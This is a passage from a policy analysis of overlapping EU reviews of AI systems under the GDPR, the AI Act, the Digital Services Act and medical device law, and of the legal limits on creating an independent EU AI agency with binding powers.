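An employer would normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using the recruitment tool from the earlier examples to rank applicants. The GDPR requires this assessment for high-risk uses of data, which include automated profiling that seriously affects people. In the assessment, the employer describes what it will do with the applicants' data, explains why this is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and chooses safeguards.

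The employer must consult the national data protection authority only if it concludes that the risk would remain high despite these safeguards. The authority then has eight weeks to give advice, or 14 in complex cases, and it can forbid the use of the data. This resembles a precautionary review, but an employer can avoid it by judging its own safeguards optimistically.

Data protection authorities can also intervene on their own initiative. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access about a month later, after improving its age checks and the information it gave users. The order came more than three years before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

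Such an authority could do much less about the model in the hospital example, because the danger there does not come from personal data. The authority could ask what personal data the developer used for training, or investigate a hospital that had protected its records badly, but it would have no reason to test the model's ability to hack. A new review would add most in cases like this.

A new review of the recruitment tool would partly repeat the employer's own assessment, but it could also provide technical information that the employer lacks. The employer usually bought the tool and knows little about how its provider trained it. If 500 employers use the same tool, one expert examination could supply the technical part of all 500 assessments. Each employer would still have to judge its own use of the tool, such as whether a recruiter checks every rejection.

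The two kinds of review can also conflict. Examiners may need to know applicants' ethnicity to test whether the tool discriminates against ethnic minorities, but the GDPR generally forbids organisations to process such data. The AI Act allows providers to use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A new review body would need a similar legal basis for its own tests.

### Fundamental rights

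From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that hires nurses with the recruitment tool would need an assessment, but a supermarket with the same tool would not. If the tool was on the market before the rules start, the transitional rules may give the hospital until August 2030.

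The hospital must describe how it will use the tool and how often, whom the tool will affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain how staff will supervise the tool and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. The hospital sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not have to wait for approval.

The AI Office published a draft questionnaire for these assessments on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited organisations to try the draft on one of their systems. The final version will be compulsory.

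In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) explains that Parliament obtained this duty during the negotiations because the Commission's proposal had emphasised fundamental rights without protecting them adequately. The idea came partly from the data protection assessment and partly from the human rights studies that companies commission for projects such as mines. Mantelero calls the lack of a method for assessing AI's effects on rights the "elephant in the room". A questionnaire helps because everyone answers the same questions, but it gives the hospital no standard for how much difference between men's and women's chances is acceptable.

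Article 27 is meant to limit repetition. If the hospital's data protection assessment already covers a point, the fundamental rights assessment only has to complement it. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two. The organisation describes its project and its AI system once, then checks separately whether it needs each assessment. But the template is 64 pages long, so a small public body would still have a lot of work to do.

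### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported 120.4 million average monthly users of its search function in the EU in October 2025 (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*). By the designation, the figure had risen to 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer users' questions by searching the web.

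OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the risks that OpenAI must assess and reduce, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, users' mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before adding any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

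The Commission has already relied on the duty to assess new features in advance. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok, which had launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing whether it was addictive. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok withdrew them within days. The Commission can therefore act against a platform for skipping an assessment, even if nobody has yet proved that the feature harms people.

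An outside auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, points out that companies choose their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to be too strict. The Commission can demand data, inspect premises and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks, a right that the AI Act does not give them.

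It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since most conversations do not involve a web search. The Next Web argues that a teenager's emotional dependence on the chatbot could be covered by neither law, because it is not a systemic risk under the AI Act and not clearly a risk of the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may be one of the "related systems" that the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess. They also note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Their reading seems better, because the same model writes the answers with or without a web search, and a user may get both kinds of answer in one conversation. But the Commission has not yet applied it.

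The Digital Services Act was also designed for a different kind of company, an intermediary that carries or finds other people's content, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* observes, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. This difference matters a great deal for rules on removing illegal posts, but less for a risk assessment, which looks at the design and use of the whole service.

In an analysis that Uuk summarises, Lena-Maria Böswald of the research organisation interface finds that the Digital Services Act is the main law for ChatGPT risks that come from the service's design, functioning and use, such as risks to elections and minors. It does not regulate how developers build or train models, so the AI Act is still needed for that. A model provider's AI Act documents can inform the platform's risk assessment but cannot replace it.

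OpenAI develops the model and runs the service, so it can supply both assessments from its own files. This is harder for a company that runs a popular chatbot on someone else's model, because the Digital Services Act does not directly bind the model's developer. The company may be unable to find out why the model gives false answers about an election, and a new review of the model could help.

Böswald thinks the main gap is in the institutions. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. The matrix could record that the platform team examines how ChatGPT presents election news, while the AI Office examines whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. It would also show any risks that neither team examines, perhaps including the teenager's dependence on the chatbot.

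The AI Act's explanatory text goes further than Böswald in letting one assessment replace the other. Under recital 118, if a model is built into a designated platform or search engine, the corresponding AI Act duties should count as fulfilled unless significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover. OpenAI might cite this to avoid a second assessment. That argument would probably fail for cyber offence and loss of control, which are mainly dangers of the model and can arise outside ChatGPT. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that the recitals only coordinate risk management and leave other conflicts between the laws unresolved.

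### Medical devices and other products

Suppose a company develops an AI tool that looks for signs of cancer in X-rays. The tool is a medical device because the company intends doctors to use it for diagnosis. The company must evaluate the clinical evidence and maintain a quality management system, and a notified body checks its work before the tool goes on sale. Afterwards, the company must keep collecting data on how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the national authority.

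From August 2028 the tool must also meet the AI Act's high-risk rules. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, find that the AI Act and the medical device rules partly repeat and partly complement each other. EU guidance encourages manufacturers to comply with both through one process. The AI Act relies on the existing conformity assessment and allows a single technical file. For medical devices, it requires incident reports only for violations of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report injuries and deaths under the medical device rules.

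The AI Act and the medical device rules are harder to combine when a tool is updated. If a tool assigns patients a 20% risk of kidney failure, but treatment improves and only 10% develop it, the maker should adjust the tool's predictions. Lee and colleagues contrast the EU with the United States, where a maker can get approval for a plan of future changes and then carry them out without applying again. The contrast is only partial, because the AI Act also exempts changes from a new assessment if the maker planned and documented them in the original one. But the medical device rules may still require the notified body to review the same change, so the maker could need permission under one law for an update that the other already allows.

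A new review of the X-ray tool alone would mostly repeat the notified body's work. A review body could add more by comparing products. If ten manufacturers build tools on the same general-purpose model, ten notified bodies may each see only one product and mistake a shared error for an isolated fault. A review body that saw all ten products could trace the error to the model.

Medical device law also leaves out products that people use for medicine without their maker's encouragement. A general chatbot is not a medical device if its provider never intended it for diagnosis, even if millions of people ask it about a lump or a rash. The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap for ChatGPT by requiring its provider to assess risks to users' physical well-being.

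The Omnibus removed an overlap when it moved most AI in machinery from the AI Act to the machinery rules. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, by two trade union officials (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker. Without a record of what the system detected, nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The officials fear a two-year gap in protection. The AI Act's rules for AI in products do not start until August 2028 either, so the greater danger is that the new safeguards in the machinery rules will be weaker.

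### Double burdens and different interests

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) criticises the AI Act for creating double burdens and overlapping enforcement. The Act applies the same rules across many sectors, including those that already have their own safety laws, so a company may have to answer to several authorities about one product. Ebers recommends better use of guidelines and standards, and changes to the sectoral laws. The study was supported by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies. These companies would gain from lighter rules, but Ebers also criticises the Act for regulating some areas too little.

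Ebers's example of opaque medical devices involves a conflict between laws as well as extra paperwork. Some AI tools diagnose more accurately than simpler ones, but nobody can fully explain their results. Medical device law permits a risk if the benefits to patients outweigh it. Ebers thinks it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off, because its requirements focus on risks. The Act lets providers keep a remaining risk that is "acceptable", and officials could interpret that word in light of the benefits. But manufacturers could not rely on this reading until officials confirmed it.

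The usual reply to Ebers is that the laws protect different interests, so two assessments of one system need not duplicate each other. Suppose the X-ray tool misses 4% of cancers, fewer than most doctors do. Of 10,000 patients with cancer, 9,000 belong to the majority population and 1,000 to an ethnic minority. The tool misses 270 cancers in the majority (3%) and 130 in the minority (13%). An examiner who looks only at the total might approve the tool, while one concerned with equal treatment would want to know why the minority's rate is over four times the majority's. In Jahangir's report, the legal scholar Natali Helberger similarly argues that the Digital Services Act extends scrutiny from the model to its use.

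That reply justifies separate judgements, but not collecting the same facts twice. Both examiners can use the same 10,000 results if the manufacturer has recorded them by group. Requesting the results again in a different format and with a different deadline gives no one any extra protection.

EU courts apply a similar distinction to fines. In *bpost* (2022), the Belgian postal regulator and the competition authority had both fined the postal company over the same discounts. The Court of Justice allowed two sets of proceedings under laws with different aims, provided that clear rules made this foreseeable, the authorities coordinated and the total penalty was proportionate. A company with €20 billion in turnover could in theory face fines of up to €600 million under the AI Act's rules on models, €800 million under the GDPR and €1.2 billion under the Digital Services Act. If authorities pursued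 it for the same conduct without coordinating, they would risk losing in court.

### Ways to combine reviews

Evidence is the easiest thing for authorities to share. Karathanasis (2025), in *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA*, proposes a "once only" principle, under which companies would not have to report the same information repeatedly. A provider could file its model's test results with one authority, and the others would use them. This works best for facts that stay the same whichever law applies, such as what data the developer used or how often the model gives a false answer. An authority would still have to check that a test suited its own question and was recent enough.

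Legislators can also name a lead authority. For AI in medical devices, the authority that supervises the devices will normally enforce the AI Act too. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems that constitute very large search engines, so the Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act for ChatGPT. That should make Böswald's shared matrix fairly easy to introduce, because it needs cooperation within the Commission and no new law.

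Data protection would be harder to include in a single review. OpenAI's European headquarters is in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority leads on most GDPR questions about ChatGPT. The EU treaties require independent authorities to supervise data protection, so legislators could not simply give that task to the Commission or to a review body that takes instructions from the Commission. A lead authority for AI could coordinate the work but would have to leave GDPR decisions to the data protection authorities. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice let a German competition authority consider whether Facebook's owner had violated the GDPR, but required it to consult the data protection authorities and not to contradict their decisions. A review body would probably have to do the same.

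Several authorities could also carry out a joint assessment, in which their officials agree on one set of tests, attend them together and then write separate conclusions. For the recruitment tool, an equality body might choose the groups to compare, the data protection authority might decide which personal data the testers could use, and the market surveillance authority might run the tests. The company would then have to prepare its system only once. But each authority would have to wait for the slowest one, so a joint assessment suits a planned review better than an emergency.

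All these arrangements require authorities to pass on information that companies want to keep secret. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only the information they strictly need. An authority could often share a finding without sharing the evidence behind it. For example, the data protection authority may need to know that a model reproduces people's addresses from its training data, but not how the developer trained it.

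Evidence collected under one law may also be unusable under another. In a 1992 case, Spanish banks had given the Commission information for a competition investigation, and the Court of Justice ruled that national authorities could not use it as evidence. The authorities could, however, treat it as a reason to open an investigation and collect the evidence themselves. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a review body that discovered a data protection problem could alert the Irish authority, but the authority might have to request the documents again. Legislators could avoid this repetition by stating in advance which authorities may use the evidence and for what purposes.

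The AI Act sets tighter limits on sharing with authorities outside the EU. The Commission and the Member States may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only when necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an agreement, the AI Office could warn another government in general terms that a model can break into hospital systems, but it could not send the provider's confidential test results.

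## Could the EU set up an independent AI agency with binding powers?

Parliament and the Council could probably create an independent AI agency without changing the treaties. How much power they could give it is less certain, because the Court of Justice allows agencies to take binding decisions only within precise limits set by law.

### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office has no legal personality. Article 3 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, defines it as a "function" of the Commission. The Office therefore cannot sign a contract or appear in court under its own name, and a provider that objects to one of its orders has to sue the Commission.

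The AI Office already existed when Parliament and the Council signed the AI Act in June 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it in the department for digital policy, where it follows the department's annual plan and the Commission's internal procedures. The department had to draw the Office's officials from its existing staff, and the EU's Digital Europe spending programme pays the operating costs.

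Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, nevertheless call the Office a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but no formal independence. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models, supports coordination among the Member States and takes part in standard-setting, much as an agency might. They see this as part of a wider EU trend towards giving tasks to specialised bodies. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, had already proposed strengthening the Office's design, including its responsibilities and scope.

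The label fits the Office's day-to-day work, but a disagreement would reveal how the Office differs from a real agency. If its scientists thought the model in the hospital example too dangerous to sell and the commissioners did not, the commissioners would prevail, whereas an agency could at least publish its own opinion.

### Whether independence would help

The Commission is already legally independent of national governments, since the treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from them. Supporters of an agency worry more about the Commission's other jobs, which include negotiating trade agreements and promoting European industry. The 2024 decision also makes supporting competitiveness one of the AI Office's tasks.

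In September 2025, according to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner held up a competition fine on Google for fear of upsetting a tariff deal with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. An order to withdraw a leading American AI model would be at least as sensitive, and delaying it could do more harm.

An agency would still face such pressure. National governments usually fill most of the seats on an agency's management board, and Parliament and the Council decide how much EU money it receives. But its director would not negotiate tariffs, and so would have less reason to soften a finding about a model to protect car exports.

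Continuity is a better argument for an agency than expertise. The Commission can reorganise its departments by internal decision, and a new set of commissioners takes office every five years, whereas abolishing an agency requires a new law. EU agencies generally hire under the same staff rules as the Commission, so an AI agency would find it just as hard to recruit specialists. Fees from providers could fund more posts, but legislators could also let the Commission charge fees.

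Keeping the Office in the Commission has advantages too. The Commission can take decisions that involve political judgement, which an agency mostly cannot. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues attribute the Office's position mainly to the need for coordination and coherent policy, and the Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against ChatGPT. Christoph adds that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the work of 27 national data protection authorities, an advantage a central agency would share.

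An office within the Commission can also be set up faster than an independent agency. The Commission's decision creating the AI Office took effect four weeks after it was signed. The Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021, and the authority will not start supervising financial institutions directly until 2028.

Without creating a new agency, the EU could make the AI Office's testing staff more independent within the Commission. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, is part of the Commission, but its head may not take instructions about investigations and can take the Commission to court to defend that independence. Parliament and the Council could give the testing staff similar protection and a right to publish their findings. The commissioners would still decide whether to restrict a model, but they could no longer hide the evidence against their decision.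 This would meet the strongest argument for independence and avoid the years of work needed to set up a new agency.

### Article 114 as a legal basis

Parliament and the Council would most likely base an AI agency on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article lets them harmonise national laws to improve the internal market, and the Council can act by qualified majority. The obvious alternative, Article 352, requires unanimity, so a single government could block the agency.

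The original AI Act, reproduced in Sedik and Christakis's *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), also cites Article 16, on data protection. Smuha explains that Article 16 supports rules on police use of biometric data. The Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) gave the AI Office its power to inspect premises, yet it cites only Article 114 as its specific legal basis.

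A law based on Article 114 must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition; preventing harm is not enough on its own. The Court of Justice held this in 2000, when it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. If a law meets this test, however, the protection of health may be a decisive reason for the legislators' choices.

A commercial AI model meets this condition fairly easily. If Germany required six months of safety tests and France required none, the same model could be on sale in France but unlawful in Germany. Common rules would remove that obstacle, even if legislators cared more about safety than about trade. The link to trade is weaker for a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, or for an agency with a general mandate to study AI's effects on society. Smuha doubts that the article is a sufficient legal basis for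 all the AI Act's rules on public authorities, and thinks a court might annul part of the Act.

The leading case on creating an agency under this article concerned ENISA, which Parliament and the Council founded in 2004 to advise on the security of computer networks. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul the founding regulation, arguing that advice does not harmonise laws and that the legislators should have used the article requiring unanimity. The Court dismissed the action in 2006 (C-217/04). It held that the legislators could consider a new body necessary to help countries apply harmonised rules in the same way, even if its advice was not binding, but that the body's tasks had to be closely linked to the laws it supported. ENISA met this test because EU directives on electronic communications already raised complex questions of network security.

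An AI agency could cite the AI Act in the same way. Its legal basis would be secure if it tested models for the risks that the Act requires providers to manage. The ENISA judgment does not settle whether an agency may issue orders, since ENISA could only advise, but the powers of later agencies offer partial guidance. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority is also based on Article 114, and its founding regulation lets it fine the institutions it supervises.

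Governments normally have about two months to ask the Court to annul a new EU law. That period has ended for the AI Act, but a regulation creating an agency would start a new one. After the deadline, a company can still argue that a law is invalid when it challenges an order based on that law. The first provider whose model the agency restricted would probably make that argument.

### How much discretion an agency may have

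The oldest limit on EU agencies comes from a dispute over a scrap-metal fund. In the 1950s the High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, let two bodies under Belgian private law run a fund that steelmakers paid into and that evened out the price of scrap. When the Italian company Meroni did not pay, the High Authority ordered it to pay nearly 55 million lire, based on the bodies' calculations.

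In 1958 the Court annulled the order (9/56). It held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court could check their use against objective criteria. It could not delegate a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy, because that would shift responsibility to people whom the treaty had not chosen. The Court also objected that the two bodies were not subject to duties that bound the High Authority, such as giving reasons for decisions.

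The Court applied this rule to a modern agency in 2014 (C-270/12). After the financial crisis, legislators had empowered the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom argued that such a ban involved political choices about the economy. The Court upheld the power because the law restricted it. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult another EU body first, and its measures lapsed after three months unless it renewed them.

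This judgment is the best precedent for an AI agency that can issue orders. The Court accepted that an EU agency may impose bans, and that technical expertise is a good reason for giving it that power. ESMA has a similar power over financial products. In 2018 it banned the sale of binary options (bets on whether a price will rise or fall) to ordinary investors throughout the EU, and it renewed the ban every three months until mid-2019.

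A more recent judgment shows when an agency needs the Commission's endorsement. In June 2017 the Spanish bank Banco Popular was about to fail. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, decided to write off the bank's shares and sell the bank to Banco Santander for €1. The Commission endorsed the plan the same day. A Spanish foundation that had held shares sued the Board. The General Court dismissed the claim but accepted that the Board was the right defendant.

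The Court of Justice disagreed in 2024 (C-551/22 P). It held that the plan became binding only through the Commission's endorsement, so the foundation should have sued the Commission. Deciding what happens to a bank involves political discretion, and under *Meroni*, an agency may not hold that power. The Board would have held it if its plan had been binding by itself.

The three cases suggest how to write an AI law, though they do not set an exact limit on the powers an agency can have. Suppose the law let an agency suspend a model for three months if, in the agency's tests, the model broke into at least one of ten standard hospital systems without human help and despite the provider's safeguards. A court could check whether these conditions were met. A power to suspend any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to society" would be much harder to defend, because the agency would be deciding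 how much risk society should accept.

However, precise criteria do not fit well with precaution, because they cover the dangers legislators have thought of, and precaution is most useful against dangers they have not foreseen. For example, a model might turn out to help people sabotage water supplies, and the ten hospital systems would not reveal it.

The law could deal with this by combining both precedents. The agency would decide alone on the listed dangers and would need the Commission's endorsement to act on any others. The endorsement need not take long, since the law normally gives the Commission 24 hours in the case of failing banks.

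### What remains with the Member States

Under the EU treaties' principle of subsidiarity, the EU may act in fields it shares with member countries only where those countries cannot achieve the aim well enough by themselves. Stahl and colleagues raise subsidiarity as a question for any European AI agency. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposal. Each country's parliament has two votes, and if objections reach 18 of the 54 votes, the Commission must normally reconsider. It may still keep the proposal if it gives reasons.

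An agency for the most capable models would easily pass the subsidiarity test. There are few such models, their providers sell them across the EU, and the 27 member states would struggle to each hire a team able to examine them. The argument is weaker for recruitment tools, because a national authority knows the local language and labour law and can speak to rejected applicants. An agency that took over supervision of every high-risk system would therefore meet more resistance, though probably in politics rather than in court, since the Court of Justice has never annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity.

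National security is a firmer limit. The treaties leave it to each Member State alone, and the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, notes that the Council pressed for a strong exclusion, but that the Act still covers systems with both civilian and military uses, such as some drones.

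The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A provider that sells the hospital model to companies is therefore unlikely to escape the rules by also selling it to an army. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet data, the Court held that EU law could apply to private companies' duties even when a government had imposed them for national security.

An AI agency would still lack some of the best evidence about the likelihood of an attack. Intelligence services may know which hospitals a hostile state is probing, or which unrepaired flaws it could exploit. The EU treaties let governments withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. The agency could test the hospital model and restrict its sale, but it would depend on each government being willing to tell it how likely an attack was.

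### Agencies that advise and agencies that decide

The EU already has agencies on both sides of this line. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks from food and pesticides, and the Commission decides what to do about them, usually after a vote by the Member States. In July 2023, for example, EFSA reported finding no critical areas of concern about the weedkiller glyphosate, although some data were missing. The Member States twice failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject a renewal, and the Commission then renewed the approval for ten years.

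The division let everyone see which part of the decision was scientific and which was political. It did not end the dispute, because critics of glyphosate also attacked EFSA's science. The European Medicines Agency works in a similar way, but the Commission almost always follows its opinions on new medicines, so the agency has much more influence than formal power. A company that disagrees with an opinion normally challenges the Commission's decision, and the court can then examine the science behind it.

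The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further and issues binding decisions itself. It certifies aircraft designs and can suspend or withdraw its certificates. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. Two days later, before investigators had established the cause, EASA grounded the aircraft in Europe. The American authority, which had certified it, followed the next day. The aircraft returned to service in Europe in January 2021.

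This is close to the quick, reversible precautionary order from technical experts that supporters of a strong AI agency want. But EASA differs from an AI regulator in two ways. Its founding law rests on the treaty's transport article instead of Article 114. It also applies detailed requirements that engineers have developed over decades, so it has less room for political judgement when it certifies a wing or an engine. No comparable requirements exist for deciding whether an AI model is safe.

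EASA cannot impose fines either. It can only ask the Commission to impose them. An airline or manufacturer can appeal most of EASA's certification decisions to a board of appeal inside the agency and then to the General Court. An AI agency would need a similar board, with members who understand the technology and took no part in the original decision.

### Four designs for an AI agency

The table applies these rules to four possible agencies, each with more power than the one before.

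| Design | Does present law suffice? | What would have to change | Most likely legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory assessor | Yes, as part of the Commission | A new regulation, if it is to be a separate agency | The agency's tasks go beyond Article 114 |
| Inspector with access rights | Partly, because the AI Office can already examine models on the market | The AI Act, plus a regulation for a separate agency | Inspections intrude too far into premises and secrets |
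| Body that can suspend a release | Partly, because the Commission can restrict models already on sale | The AI Act, plus a regulation for a separate agency | The agency has too much discretion, or the suspension is disproportionate |
| Licensing authority | No | A new regulation, or a major amendment of the AI Act | Licensing is disproportionate, or the agency has too much discretion |

The Commission could set up an advisory assessor at any time, as it set up the AI Office. It can also create executive agencies without a new law from Parliament and the Council, but these manage EU programmes and may not make political choices. A fully independent assessor would need its own regulation. Alternatively, legislators could extend the mandate of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would be suited to assessing hacking risks but not risks from biological weapons or manipulation.

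After the ENISA judgment, a government would have little chance of overturning a regulation that created an assessor closely tied to the AI Act. A provider normally could not ask a court to annul an unfavourable opinion, because the opinion would not bind the provider. It would have to wait until the Commission acted on the opinion. If the assessor had wrongly published a trade secret, the provider could claim damages.

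Stix compares an independent AI inspector to the European Court of Auditors and the European Ombudsman. The EU treaties establish both of those bodies, so an inspector created by regulation would be easier for later legislators to weaken. Both also mainly examine public institutions, whereas an AI inspector would examine private companies and would need legal rights against them.

At present only the Commission may supervise model providers, so legislators would have to amend the AI Act before another body could demand access to a model. They would also have to add a right to enter laboratories. The AI Office has this right for the AI systems it supervises but not for models. *Meroni* should cause little difficulty, because an inspector establishes facts and does not set policy.

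Companies would more likely object to the intrusion. The Omnibus offers a model for handling such objections. When an inspection needs a national judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

An EU inspector would need permission to enter a laboratory in California. Under the EU's medicines rules, European inspectors visit factories in other countries, and a manufacturer that refuses them may be unable to sell its medicine in the EU. The EU could set a similar condition for AI providers. To allow inspections during development, legislators would also have to narrow the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing, and show that inspecting unfinished models serves the internal market.

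An agency that could suspend a release would face the most serious legal challenge over its discretion. Legislators would first have to decide in the AI Act whether anyone may stop a first release. They could then give the agency a power modelled on ESMA's, limited to defined dangers and to three months at a time, and require it to consult the Scientific Panel and hear the provider. The agency would have to give fresh reasons for each renewal. Otherwise, a temporary suspension could become permanent by default.

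The provider would probably ask the president of the General Court to lift the suspension while the case was pending. It would have to show that it faced serious and irreparable damage. Lost sales are not usually enough unless they threaten the company's survival. The president would also weigh the danger to the public, as in *Pfizer*. A large provider could therefore struggle to get the suspension lifted quickly, while a small company with a single product would have a better chance.

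A licensing authority would change the AI Act most, but Article 114 can support a licensing system. In 2003 the EU introduced one for smoke flavourings in food. EFSA assesses the flavourings and the Commission decides which to allow. The United Kingdom challenged the use of the internal market article (now Article 114) and lost in 2005 (C-66/04). The Court accepted that legislators could harmonise a market in stages if they fixed the essential elements themselves.

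For AI, the safest option would be to follow the same division, with an agency testing models and the Commission granting licences. An agency modelled on EASA could grant licences alone only if the law first specified in some detail what a safe model must be able to withstand. Writing those requirements today would risk locking in the wrong ones. Providers would also have a good case that requiring a licence for every model, even weak ones, is disproportionate.

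The agency could not update the law's essential requirements by itself either. ESMA drafts many technical standards for financial markets, but the Commission adopts them. An AI agency could similarly propose a new test for hacking ability and leave the Commission to make it binding. This would slow changes but keep political responsibility with an institution that the European Parliament can dismiss.

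### The reviews in Article 112

The AI Act sets a schedule for deciding some of these questions. Article 112 requires the Commission to assess the Act at fixed intervals, and the Omnibus did not change that article's wording.

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether supervision and governance need to become more effective, and whether the categories of high-risk use or the transparency rules should change |
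| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office works well, has enough powers and needs an upgrade or more resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked in the first years, and again whether an agency is needed |

The European Commission's *Article 112* ties the question of an agency to resolving "any identified shortcomings". The Commission must therefore consider an agency, but it does not have to propose one. The reports due in 2029 and 2031 must include a proposal to amend the Act only "where appropriate". The Commission can also propose changes sooner if they are necessary.

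The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules without moving these dates. The first reports are due the same day the rules for AI in medical devices and other products start to apply. By then, the rules for recruitment tools will have applied for only eight months. The Commission will have two full years of experience enforcing the rules against model providers, so in 2028 it can say much more about the AI Office's power over models than about high-risk systems.

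The Act also requires the four-yearly reports due from 2028 to pay special attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the progress of technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. None of this would show whether the AI Office had missed a dangerous model or taken too long to examine one. It would be more useful to record how many days pass between an expert alert and a decision, and how often the Commission rejects its own scientists' advice.

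Article 112 also requires the AI Office to develop an objective method for evaluating risk levels, with outside participation. This could make the Commission's choices easier to check, but the method covers only high-risk uses, prohibited practices and transparency duties. The article does not require an equivalent method for the systemic risks of general-purpose models, where a new agency would probably have the most work.

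The Commission would be judging its own office, and an honest assessment might lead it to recommend giving up some of its power. Article 112 reduces this conflict of interest a little by requiring the Commission to take account of the views of Parliament, the Council, the AI Board and other relevant bodies. An outside evaluation, perhaps by the European Court of Auditors, would reduce it further.

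If the Commission proposed an agency in August 2029 and the process took as long as it did for the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, the agency would begin supervising companies in early 2036. The treaties let Parliament request a proposal without waiting for the report, and the Commission must explain any refusal. Parliament made such a request for a robotics agency in 2017.
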